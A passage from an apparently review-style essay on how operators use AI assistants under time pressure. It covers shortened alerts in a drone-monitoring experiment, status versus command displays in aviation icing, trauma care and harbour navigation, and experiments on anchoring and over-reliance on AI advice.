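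A briefing before each scene covered about three-quarters of the coming problems in half of the scenes and about 30% in the other half. The planner assisted 58 participants. The other 56 had a comparison assistant, which named each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time, and filled any short gap at the end with a beep.

| | Planner | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
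| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Detected after a thin briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Detected after a fuller briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems missing from the briefing that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems announced | 83.2% | 0% |
| Late problems detected | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

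The late problems began in the fourth or fifth of the seven steps, by which time the comparison assistant had no room for another full alert. The planner's users were also better at telling real problems from harmless readings, so they did not detect more problems simply by clicking on everything. After a thin briefing, they were typically about half a second faster too.

Participants understood the shortened alerts well. Their first click after one was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% expected from choosing at random among the readings that fitted the words. By the end of the scene, they had found the right reading after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. Because they had to work out the missing part, they took 620 milliseconds longer to click after the end of a shortened alert than after the end of a full one. But the shortened alerts were more than a second shorter,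 so participants still clicked about half a second sooner, counting from the alert's first word.

The 29.0% makes the inference look more impressive than it was, because a participant who heard "battery low" could look at four battery readings and see which number was critical without remembering the briefing. Das and colleagues controlled for the number on the screen and found that, among the readings that fitted an alert, participants were still more likely to click first on one they had expected to become critical. Each step up a three-point scale of expectation raised the odds by 58%. So prior knowledge helped, but the experiment does not show how well people would cope if they had to rely on it alone.

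Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested whether people would make this effort for a machine. They gave 40 people a game much like the one with the blue square, in which players divided 100 points among the objects the sender might mean. Players gave the object favoured by the model an average of 60.4 points when they believed ChatGPT had sent the message, compared with 70.8 in an earlier study where players believed the sender was another adult. Guessing between the two possible objects would give about 50. Yet most players in the ChatGPT group thought ChatGPT was capable of the reasoning required.

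Participants in DroneWorld had more reason to cooperate because they knew what the assistant could expect them to know. A fictional Mission Control had given them and the assistant the same briefing. An airline crew or a surgical team could get the same effect by briefing the assistant along with everyone else.

### What did not improve

After each scene, participants marked which readings they thought had been critical. Those who used the planner were no more accurate than the others, and one of them wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". They may never have formed a full picture of the scene, or they may have formed one and lost it. The experiment cannot show which. The difference matters much more to an anaesthetist who has to hand over the patient, or to a plant operator whose next decision depends on the last three faults, than to someone who only has to click in time.

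Detection among well-briefed participants did not clearly improve either, as the 3.3-point gap could be due to chance. This was surprising because the simulations and Das and colleagues' preregistered prediction both had the planner helping most where people already knew most. Well-briefed people did fairly well even with the comparison assistant, because they were ready for most of what it left out. With the planner, people did about equally well however much of the scene the briefing had covered.

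Participants did not find the planner more demanding or frustrating, even though they had to fill in what it left out. They agreed somewhat more strongly that it had told them what they needed to know, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

### Was it the shorter wording that helped?

The two assistants differed in which problems they announced, when, and in how much detail. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore cannot show that shortening caused the improvement.

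The alerts listed for each scene suggest that choosing which problems to announce mattered at least as much as shortening the alerts. In seven of the ten scenes with a thin briefing, the planner and the comparison assistant each gave two full alerts. In one of these scenes, the briefing had covered a low battery on drone 1 but not the two problems that followed on drone 2. The comparison assistant announced the battery and the first problem on drone 2, then had time only for a beep. The planner left out the battery and announced both problems on drone 2. The planner's advantage was concentrated in scenes with thin briefings, so much of it probably came from omitting whole alerts rather than words.

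Advance knowledge may explain some of the rest. In that scene, the planner gave no alert during the first step, when the battery was the only problem, so it was able to give one when the next problem began. The researchers had worked out its alerts in advance, knowing everything that would happen. A real assistant might forecast a draining battery, but it could hardly know that a rotor was about to fail. Some of the gap between 83.2% and zero for late problems therefore reflects knowledge that no working system would have.

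Testing a third assistant would help separate these explanations. It would leave out the problems covered in the briefing, name the others in full, and react to each problem only after it had begun. If its users did nearly as well as the planner's users, designers could get most of the benefit without operators having to interpret partial messages.

### When the assistant misjudges the listener

The researchers wrote the briefings, so the planner's user model matched what each participant had been told. It was still imperfect because participants sometimes forgot. Questions before each scene showed that they remembered the briefing in 93.6% of trials when it was less detailed and 88.0% when it was more detailed. A working assistant would have to estimate what the operator had noticed and remembered, and would sometimes be wrong.

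If the assistant shortens an alert for someone who doesn't know the omitted information and has only the words to go on, that person's first click would be right 29.0% of the time instead of 92.7%. If the assistant makes this mistake with 10% of alerts, correct first clicks would fall to about 86% (0.9 × 92.7 + 0.1 × 29.0), and with 20% they would fall to about 80%. The true figures in DroneWorld would probably be higher, because the operator can look up the critical number on the screen. They could be lower for a surgeon who cannot look away from the patient to check and who acts on the wrong guess.

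The same numbers give a rough limit on how often the assistant can misjudge what a listener knows before shortening alerts stops helping. Each shortened alert saves one step, so three of them make room for one more full alert. Detection of late problems was 42 points higher with the planner, which announced most of them, so this estimate uses 42 points as the gain from the extra alert. Three shortened alerts lose about 8 points in total compared with full ones if the assistant judges the listeners correctly, and each misjudgement loses roughly another 66. On these figures, the gain disappears once the assistant is wrong about 17% of the time. This is only a guide, because it combines different measures and attributes the planner's whole advantage on late problems to the extra alert.

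Leaving out something operators don't know is also a much worse mistake than repeating something they do know, because they may then miss the problem, whereas repetition wastes about a second. These omissions would probably be most common when several problems arise together. Operators are most likely to overlook things then, and in the simulations that was also when planning ahead led the assistant to shorten more of its alerts.

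An assistant that decides what to omit the way people do in conversation may leave out too much. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 1991 study by Krauss and Fussell in which speakers overestimated how much their listeners knew. People partly make up for this by starting with a short description and adding to it if the listener looks puzzled or asks a question.

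That kind of repair is unreliable when one partner is an AI. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which the human gives the instructions and the AI picks out the piece. The models they tested asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. When 210 people judged recordings of such exchanges, those who saw only the AI's usual replies accepted 78% of its wrong choices. A misunderstanding can therefore pass without either side noticing. An assistant that shortens its alerts should watch for the operator's response and repeat the alert in full if none comes. The DroneWorld planner could not do this because its alerts were fixed in advance.

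### Estimating awareness from gaze

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking the operator questions. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) points out that nobody can do this during most real operations. An eye tracker doesn't interrupt the operator, so several groups have tried to use gaze instead.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a system to decide which readings to highlight on a four-drone display. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score:

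score = −Σ w × |actual value − value the operator believes| − H × number of highlights

The weight w reflects a reading's importance. It is 100 for whether a rotor is working and 1 for the distance to the drone's target. The penalty for each highlight, H, is 500. An operator who wrongly believes that a rotor is working loses 100 points at each step, so showing a highlight for one step is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about five steps of this error.

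The system was trained with a simulated user rather than real operators. A model of visual attention, tuned on data from earlier participants, predicted where this user would look next. After one look at a reading, the user's belief about it was exactly right. In one example, the system highlighted a rotor that had started working again, and removed the highlight once the user had looked at it. It left the dangerous wind speed beside the rotor unmarked because the user had already seen it. In other cases, the system failed to highlight things it should have. Klößner and colleagues give no detection rates, and they warn that the system's behaviour depends heavily on the gaze model and the size of the penalty.

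A little evidence comes from real eye trackers. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) asked 25 students, most of them in military training, to protect a simulated convoy using several large screens. If a participant had not looked at an important change within three seconds, a message or flashing box drew attention to it. Each participant did one run with these cues and one without.

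Overall scores were better with the cues, but the order of the runs made a large difference. Participants who started without cues improved clearly in their second run, when they had them. Those who started with cues did about as well in their second run without them. Practice helping about as much as the cues would explain this, since the first group had gained both by its second run, while the second group had gained practice but lost the cues. The cues did not make participants significantly faster to decide after an interruption. It is unclear how the cues worked, since 88% of participants said they had not noticed them.

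Jei and colleagues' system added a cue when someone had not looked, so its typical mistake was an unnecessary flash. A planner that shortens messages would have to use gaze less cautiously, omitting information because someone has looked. This is riskier because a person can look at a reading while thinking about something else. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) warns that a look does not guarantee processing.

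Situation awareness also involves more than seeing. In a study of people giving CPR while incidents happened around them, *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) counted awareness as good only if participants had perceived an incident, understood it and made a sensible decision that matched what they did. An eye tracker records only where people look, so a system has to infer whether they noticed or understood what was there. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) improved such inferences by adding the properties of objects on the road and a model of what drivers see peripherally and remember.

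A cautious assistant could treat gaze as one of several kinds of evidence that an operator knows something. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) describes a household robot that ranks its evidence for what a person knows. Facts the person has told the robot rank highest, followed by facts the person has perceived, then facts the person has only agreed with in the past. A control-room assistant could require the highest rank before shortening any critical information. Reading a new shutdown order back aloud is much better evidence that an operator knows it than glancing at it on a screen.

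## Should the assistant describe the hazard or say what to do?

Every alert in DroneWorld described a problem, and participants always responded by clicking on the reading. In most emergencies, the operator also has to choose a response. A command display specifies which response to make, while a status display leaves the operator to decide.

At the solvent plant, a status display might read "Probable leak in solvent pipe. Vapour could reach heater in 12 minutes." A command display might read "Turn off heater, then close valve." The command saves the operator from having to work out what to do, and it gives the new order of the shutdown steps, which the operator may not remember. The description takes longer to act on, but the operator can check it against other evidence. An operator who knows that a technician is standing by the pipe can see that the description doesn't mention her, and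 will probably radio her first. With the command, the operator can't tell whether the assistant has allowed for her.

There are also steps in between. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* ranks a general alarm below one that names the critical situation, and ranks that below one that also advises a response. Each step up adds a way for the assistant to be wrong. A general alarm can only be false or missing. A specific one can also name the wrong fault, and advice can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right.

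### Pilots with an unreliable icing aid

Ice on an aircraft's wing can make the wing stall and lose much of its lift. The pilot usually responds by lowering the nose and adding power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make the tailplane stall instead, and the nose then drops by itself. The pilot has to pull the nose up and retract the flaps, so the right response to one kind of stall can make the other kind worse.

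Pilots cannot always tell where the ice is. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. They may not be able to see the tailplane, however. The researchers were developing an assistant that uses a neural network, a model trained on data, to estimate from the aircraft's behaviour how badly ice is affecting it.

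Nadine Sarter, a member of that group, helped test two kinds of display for such an assistant. In *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, one had a command display that showed how to respond, and one had neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time. The experiment also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when it began and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

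Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate but left them worse off than having no display when they were inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues, who combine the results for the two displays, report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without a display, 18% of the time with accurate information and 89% of the time with inaccurate information. At those rates, a display that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89). It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without a display. This assumes that the approaches with wrong information were otherwise no harder than the rest.

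Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work, including medicine and process control, unless designers can assume that the assistant is perfectly reliable.

Taken literally, that advice would rule out nearly every command display, including the collision warnings that pilots have to follow within 5 seconds. Bragg and colleagues are less strict. They suggest commands for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays where a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has more time. These criteria can conflict, because a stall close to the ground is urgent and the wrong response to it could be fatal.

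The status display also made performance worse when it was wrong, so describing the hazard is not automatically safe. A display that shows ice on the wing is presenting an interpretation of the evidence, and if that interpretation is wrong, a pilot who believes it can choose the wrong recovery without being told what to do. Operators can notice the error only if they have something to check the description against. The simulator did reproduce the shaking that ice causes in the airframe and controls, but such signs are difficult to interpret, which is why pilots wanted an aid.

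### What older experiments found

The result agreed with earlier work. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury found that a faulty aid in a simulated air-defence task did more harm when it recommended actions than when it gave status information.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled both of these studies with 16 others. Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by how much the machine did, using Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, which run from gathering information to carrying out an action. They then calculated how closely that ranking matched each result, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive figure means the result rose with more automation.

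| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped people while it worked but left them less able to cope when it stopped. Six of the experiments compared designs that only interpreted the evidence, as a status display does, with designs that also chose an action, as a command display does. In those six, the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the risk rises most when automation moves from interpreting evidence to choosing an action.

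The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the figures for each experiment, only two of the six measured how people performed after the automation broke down, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both. The type of failure was also different. The automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand, whereas Sarter and Schroeder's pilots had an aid that kept working but gave them wrong messages. The meta-analysis counted mistakes caused by wrong messages under situation awareness, where the results were mixed. Five studies found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

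Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the experiments varied in complexity. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they regard such systems as essentially unpredictable. Their objection applies more to a control room with dozens of screens than to one pilot with one display. It is a good reason to test each design with the people who will use it.

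### Clinicians deciding on transfusion and surgery

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) more recently tested an AI assistant for teams that treat badly injured children. They had 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems, all certified in trauma care, work alone through 12 simulated cases based on real patients. In each case, the clinician listened to a spoken report of about a minute and a half and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or other urgent treatment. The researchers analysed the decisions on transfusion and neurosurgery.

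In three cases, the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the report went on and highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two treatments when the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. Each clinician was due to receive nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, all three on borderline decisions.

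The researchers excluded one clinician who had trouble with the videos, which left 816 decisions. They compared the odds of a correct decision, meaning the number of correct decisions for each incorrect one.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
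| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first result is statistically significant. Without support, the clinicians were right about 56% of the time. With information and recommendations, they were right on 64% of the answers they settled during the report and 68% of those they settled afterwards. Neither display made them slower.

Information alone may still help, since the confidence interval for its effect runs from a moderate harm to a benefit larger than 1.80. The experiment was also less likely to detect an effect of information alone, because it collected only 204 decisions with that display, compared with 408 with the recommendations. The last row of the table, which matters most to a designer choosing between the two displays, is inconclusive.

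The recommendations also changed few answers. In about a third of the decisions, the clinician had finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians who had already selected the wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared switched to the right one in only 15 of 66 decisions. Wrong recommendations did little damage because clinicians who already had the right answer abandoned it in only 2 of 31 decisions.

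The clinicians were already doing better in the cases with recommendations before any recommendation appeared. Of the answers they settled during the spoken report, 64% were right in those cases and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap exists because the 64% excludes wrong answers that clinicians later corrected. Adding back the answers they changed after seeing a recommendation lowers the 64% to roughly 62%, so most of the gap remains. It could be due to chance or to differences between the cases, or clinicians may have listened differently when they expected a recommendation, and none of these explanations involves the quality of the advice.

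Clinicians questioned the recommendations more than the summaries. Twelve ignored the recommendations, and participants often worried about bias, over-reliance or the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation. Few had these concerns about the information display, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that a summary can also mislead by emphasising the wrong finding or leaving one out. Their display did not show which findings the team had yet to collect.

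An operator who distrusts commands but accepts descriptions without checking them could be more vulnerable to a wrong description. But the evidence for this attitude comes from comments made after the experiment. The deliberate errors were all in the recommendations, so the experiment cannot show whether the clinicians would have noticed a mistake in the summary.

### Hazards that people and models overlook

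The choice between a description and a command matters only once a person or a system has noticed the hazard. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which ten pilots each supervised four drones surveying a wildfire. The pilots faced two problems, a battery that began to drain unusually fast on one drone and weather that reduced visibility for all four. Without an assistant, only two pilots acted on the battery fault and five on the weather, even though the control station displayed information about both. With an assistant, all ten acted on both problems.

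The assistant both described the hazard and recommended what to do. It showed a risk score from 0 to 100, with a graph of the past four minutes, and sent a message when the score changed. At a score of 50, it also recommended an action, such as sending the drones back to base, and selected that action on the screen so the pilot only had to confirm it. Nine pilots followed the recommendations, and one acted before they appeared.

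The experiment cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the alert. Many of the pilots who did nothing had probably not noticed the problem, so a simple alert might have been enough. Dulchinos and colleagues also scripted the advice to fit each event, so the pilots never had to catch a mistake. Ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust were about the same with and without the assistant.

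A risk score is also a poor description by itself, because a pilot who sees a score of 60 cannot tell whether the battery or the weather is responsible. Pilots could find out by typing "why" or holding the cursor over the score. Several wanted to see the reasons for the recommendations without asking, and one complained that the explanation disappeared too quickly. A physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed was similarly unsure whether the label "medium risk" meant that the system was recommending the treatment.

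The assistant can also miss or misread a hazard. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) gave 40 harbour scenes to vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words. Each scene contained a fire, a person in the water, a warning sign or the flag that signals divers below. Each model had to describe the hazard, explain why it mattered and suggest a safe response in general terms. It also had to choose one of several numbered paths for the boat or keep the boat where it was.

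The best models scored 0.87 out of 1 for their descriptions and general advice. In 68% of scenes, the model that was best at choosing a path picked one that at least 60% of human raters found acceptable. Always keeping the boat in place would have met that standard in 45%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because another AI model graded the descriptions and gave partial credit, whereas a path was either acceptable or not. Still, Christensen and colleagues think the main difficulty is turning an understanding of the scene into a specific action.

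If so, such a model's commands will be wrong more often than its descriptions, which is a separate argument for status displays. Sarter and Schroeder did not need to consider this argument because they set the reliability of their aid themselves.

The worst descriptions were mostly of small or distant hazards. Of the answers about the divers' flag, 64% scored in the lowest quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for a person in the water and 1% for fire. Some models mistook the flag or the person for a harmless buoy. Yet some of these answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which is sensible advice almost anywhere in a harbour.

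If the assistant mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy and says only "slow down", the operator has no reason to object and may pass slowly over the diver. Saying "buoy ahead, slow down" lets the operator check the camera picture and recognise the flag. Newer models will probably miss fewer flags than these 2025 models, but when a model does misread a scene, a description can expose a mistake that a plausible command could hide.

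### Why the results differ

Wrong information did severe harm in the icing experiment and very little in the trauma experiment. The error rates were similar, at 30% for the icing aid and 25% for the trauma recommendations, so they cannot explain much of the difference.

The amount of other evidence each group had probably explains more. The clinicians heard the whole case, and any wrong recommendation appeared beside an accurate summary. Most had chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared, which may have protected them from bad advice but also made them slow to accept good advice. The pilots had much less other evidence, because the display showed them something they could not easily see or feel for themselves.

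Expertise may matter in a similar way. Both the pilots and the clinicians were professionals, but the clinicians had trained for the particular decisions they faced. The survey that Bragg and colleagues describe found gaps and misconceptions in what pilots know about icing. Wrong information was especially harmful in unfamiliar conditions. An expert who can judge the situation independently is partly protected from wrong information, whether the assistant describes the hazard or says what to do.

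The two experiments also tested different things. Sarter and Schroeder compared a description with a command. Mastrianni and colleagues never showed a recommendation without the information, so their result supports adding a recommendation to a description but does not address replacing the description with a recommendation. Both experiments were small, with nine pilots per group in the first and 34 clinicians analyzed in the second. Commands may be riskier when operators have nothing to check them against, and recommendations may be helpful, or at least harmless, when operators can check them.

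The time budget affects how much a command is worth when it is right. Suppose the assistant is right with probability p. Let G be the extra benefit of a command over a description when both are right, and L the extra loss when both are wrong. The command is the better choice if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

In an invented example, a correct command saves time worth 10 points and a wrong one does 40 points of extra harm. Giving a command is then better if the assistant is right more than 80% of the time. In a slower emergency, where the time saved is worth only 2 points, the assistant has to be right more than 95% of the time. By contrast, a pilot who gets a collision warning has no time to turn a description into a manoeuvre, so nearly all the benefit depends on the command.

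Independent evidence lowers L because it helps the operator catch more wrong commands. If the assistant is better at describing hazards than at choosing actions, each task needs its own p, and a command must save more time to be worthwhile.

### What a combined display could look like

An assistant can both describe the hazard and say what to do if the operator has more than a few seconds to respond. Bragg and colleagues proposed this for the icing assistant. A strip across the pilot's field of view draws attention to the problem and extends around the affected instrument. A small diagram then shows where the ice is, a graph shows how it is developing, and another panel shows how reliable the system currently is. The main flight display marks the pitch and bank angles the pilot should not exceed. These limits are a mild form of command, because they rule out dangerous manoeuvres but leave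 the pilot to choose among the rest.

Christensen and colleagues tried a simpler combination on a real boat. The operator on shore saw the chosen path and a short text that gave the divers' flag as the reason to keep clear. The whole system worked in five trials, but the model took about 30 seconds to respond, which would be fast enough for the solvent leak but far too slow for a collision warning.

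A combined message for the solvent plant could read: "Probable leak, solvent pipe: flow in exceeds flow out. Vapour could reach heater in 12 minutes. Turn off heater, then close valve. Unknown: anyone near the pipe?" Its 27 words take about seven seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The last line follows a suggestion by Mastrianni and colleagues that displays should show which information is missing. It would prompt the operator to think of the technician, whom the assistant cannot detect.

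The format of the description affects how quickly people can use it. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to identify a system's state from four readings, shown either as numbers or as a polygon whose shape depended on them. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people read the polygon faster when the readings clearly indicated one state, but the numbers faster when the readings were ambiguous. When Coury and Boulette cut the time available to as little as a quarter of what each person normally needed, both format and ambiguity again affected performance. A format chosen because it is quick to read in clear cases may therefore slow operators down in ambiguous ones, when they most need to check the assistant's diagnosis.

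When there are only seconds to act, the assistant can describe the hazard first and then say what to do. Aircraft collision-warning equipment already works this way. Pilots usually get an alert about the hazard several seconds before the instruction, so they have some idea of the reason for the instruction when it arrives.

The main risk of a combined display is that operators under pressure will read only the instruction, so the display works like a command display. Researchers could test this by occasionally pairing an instruction with a description that contradicts it and counting how many people notice. Designers can make the reason harder to skip by putting it in the instruction. "Divers below, keep clear" is only two words longer than "keep clear", and if the assistant has mistaken an ordinary buoy for a dive flag, the operator can see the mistake.

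## How does time pressure change the use people make of AI advice?

People who are short of time tend to stay close to whatever they started from, whether that was the AI's advice or a judgement they had already made. An operator in a hurry who sees the advice "keep clear" first may follow it without looking at the buoy, while one who has already decided that the water ahead is safe may wrongly carry on.

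In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people adjust away from a starting point, which psychologists call an anchor, but usually stop too soon. Adjusting takes time and effort, so a hurried person is likely to adjust less.

### Too much weight on one source

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe both mistakes with one equation. For a choice between two explanations, it gives the odds that a person arrives at:

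final odds = evidence^α × advice^β × prior belief^γ

Each term on the right is a ratio that shows how strongly that source favours one explanation over the other. The exponents are all 1 for someone who weighs everything correctly. Someone gives too much weight to the advice if β is above 1, and to what they believed beforehand if γ is above 1.

Suppose the operator at the solvent plant first thinks a faulty gauge is four times as likely as a leak, so the prior odds of a leak are 1 to 4. An assistant that is right three times out of four then reports a leak, which multiplies the odds by 3. If the other evidence fits both explanations equally well, the correct odds are 3 to 4, a 43% chance of a leak, so the operator has good reason to check. With β at 2, the operator would put the chance at 69%. With γ at 2, they would put it at 16% and probably blame the gauge.

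The equation cannot predict which mistake haste will cause. Experiments suggest that this depends on whether the person sees the advice before or after forming a judgement, and on which stage of the decision is rushed.

### When the advice comes first

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences, together with an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so anyone who had learned the task had reason to disagree with the AI.

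People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI in about 10% of the other cases, however long they had, so extra time did not simply make them more inclined to disagree. To encourage people to rely on the AI, the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they then saw were right.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether an assistant could use this result to divide limited time among cases. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Overall, this group answered correctly about 61% of the time, much the same as people who had 17.5 seconds for every case and people who worked without the AI.

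The most useful comparison is for cases in which the AI was both unsure and wrong:

| | Time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Advice | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| Advice | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| Advice, with a note that the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Extra time had almost no effect here unless people also knew why they had it. Even then, they did 18 points worse than people who never saw the advice. Giving people more time therefore does not reliably counteract wrong advice they have already seen.

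However, time pressure does not always make people rely more on advice they receive before they look for themselves. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, using a mouse to uncover a small part of each image at a time. Some had 5 seconds per image and others had 10. In half of the trials, two seconds before the image appeared, an automated aid indicated whether the bag contained a threat. The aid was right 85% of the time.

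The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more weapons. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the aid affected the hurried group more, as it should have if haste had made people rely more on it. Accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

The published averages imply that the whole loss came from false alarms. People found about 90% of the weapons with or without the aid, but they correctly cleared about 83% of the harmless bags with it, compared with 87% without it. The aid itself gave eight false alarms for every miss. The extra bag searches did not bring the increase in weapons found that might have made them acceptable to an airport.

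These novices had little to gain from the aid because they were slightly more accurate without it than the aid was alone. Rieger and colleagues note that time pressure was much stronger in earlier studies where it did increase reliance. A person with almost no time to search has little choice but to follow the aid.

### When people make a judgement first

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited how long people had to form their own opinion. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

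Judging from the averages, first answers were about 63% correct after two seconds of viewing and 68% after ten. With the system's help, accuracy rose to 77.6% and 79.8%, so the advice closed roughly half of the gap between the two viewing times. People changed 17.7% of their answers after the shortest viewing and 14.8% after the longest.

Hurried people also made more mistakes, so they disagreed with a mostly correct system more often. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that people accepted the system's answer in a little under half of their disagreements after either viewing time. Haste may therefore have increased apparent reliance by giving people more reason to change their answers, without making them much more deferential.

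People did not judge the advice well. They would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had always copied it. They also abandoned correct answers when the system was wrong. With two seconds of viewing, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its starting level, and with ten seconds it fell by 31%. This difference could be due to chance, because each person saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the experiment does not show whether time pressure makes people accept more bad advice.

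People were much more likely to change their first answer when they were unsure of it. When the system was right, they changed 30% of the answers they had called guesses and 7% of those they had called definite. When it was wrong, they changed 33% and 7%. People seem to have responded to their own doubt rather than to the quality of the advice, which they had little way to judge because the faces had disappeared before it arrived.

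Time pressure can also apply after the advice arrives. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separately varied the time for a first answer and the time for weighing the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision, though they generally kept their first answers.

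More time made people follow the AI more in this experiment and less in the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. Both results make sense if time helps people move away from their starting point, which was the AI's advice for Rastogi's participants and their own answers for Cao's.

### What deciding first gains and loses

If operators tend to stay with their first view, a designer could withhold the assistant's advice until they have formed one. They would then have to examine the evidence on their own first, and any disagreement with the advice would give them a reason to look again. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how much time this takes.

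Their participants played doctors who treated sick aliens by working through a list of rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw timers, one of which showed a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per patient.

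| | No advice | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without timers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Score with timers | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per patient without timers | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per patient with timers | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Faulty advice followed without timers | – | 41% | 36% |
| Faulty advice followed with timers | – | 59% | 44% |

Time pressure greatly lowered the scores of people who worked alone, but hardly affected the scores of people who had AI advice. It also made people who saw the advice before answering follow much more of the faulty advice. Giving their own answer first reduced this, but added 14 seconds per patient for people under time pressure, which is about as long as the shortest collision warnings that pilots get.

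Scores were only 2 points higher, on a scale of 100, when people decided first, and the difference could be due to chance. The gain may have been small because people who have committed to an answer resist good advice as well as bad, as the trauma clinicians did. If the gain is real, it justifies a 14-second delay only when each second loses less than about 0.14 points. In the milder version of the Shuttle example, where each second lost 2 points, deciding first would lose 28 points to gain 2.

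Answering before seeing the advice helped some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how often they followed faulty advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who followed it more often scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The other group did about equally well either way, but was faster with the advice first. People's tendency to follow faulty advice was fairly stable, since their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted it in the second. An assistant could therefore ask for a first answer only from operators who tend to follow advice too readily, and only in difficult cases. However, this analysis was exploratory, and a real assistant would have to recognise a difficult case without knowing the answer.

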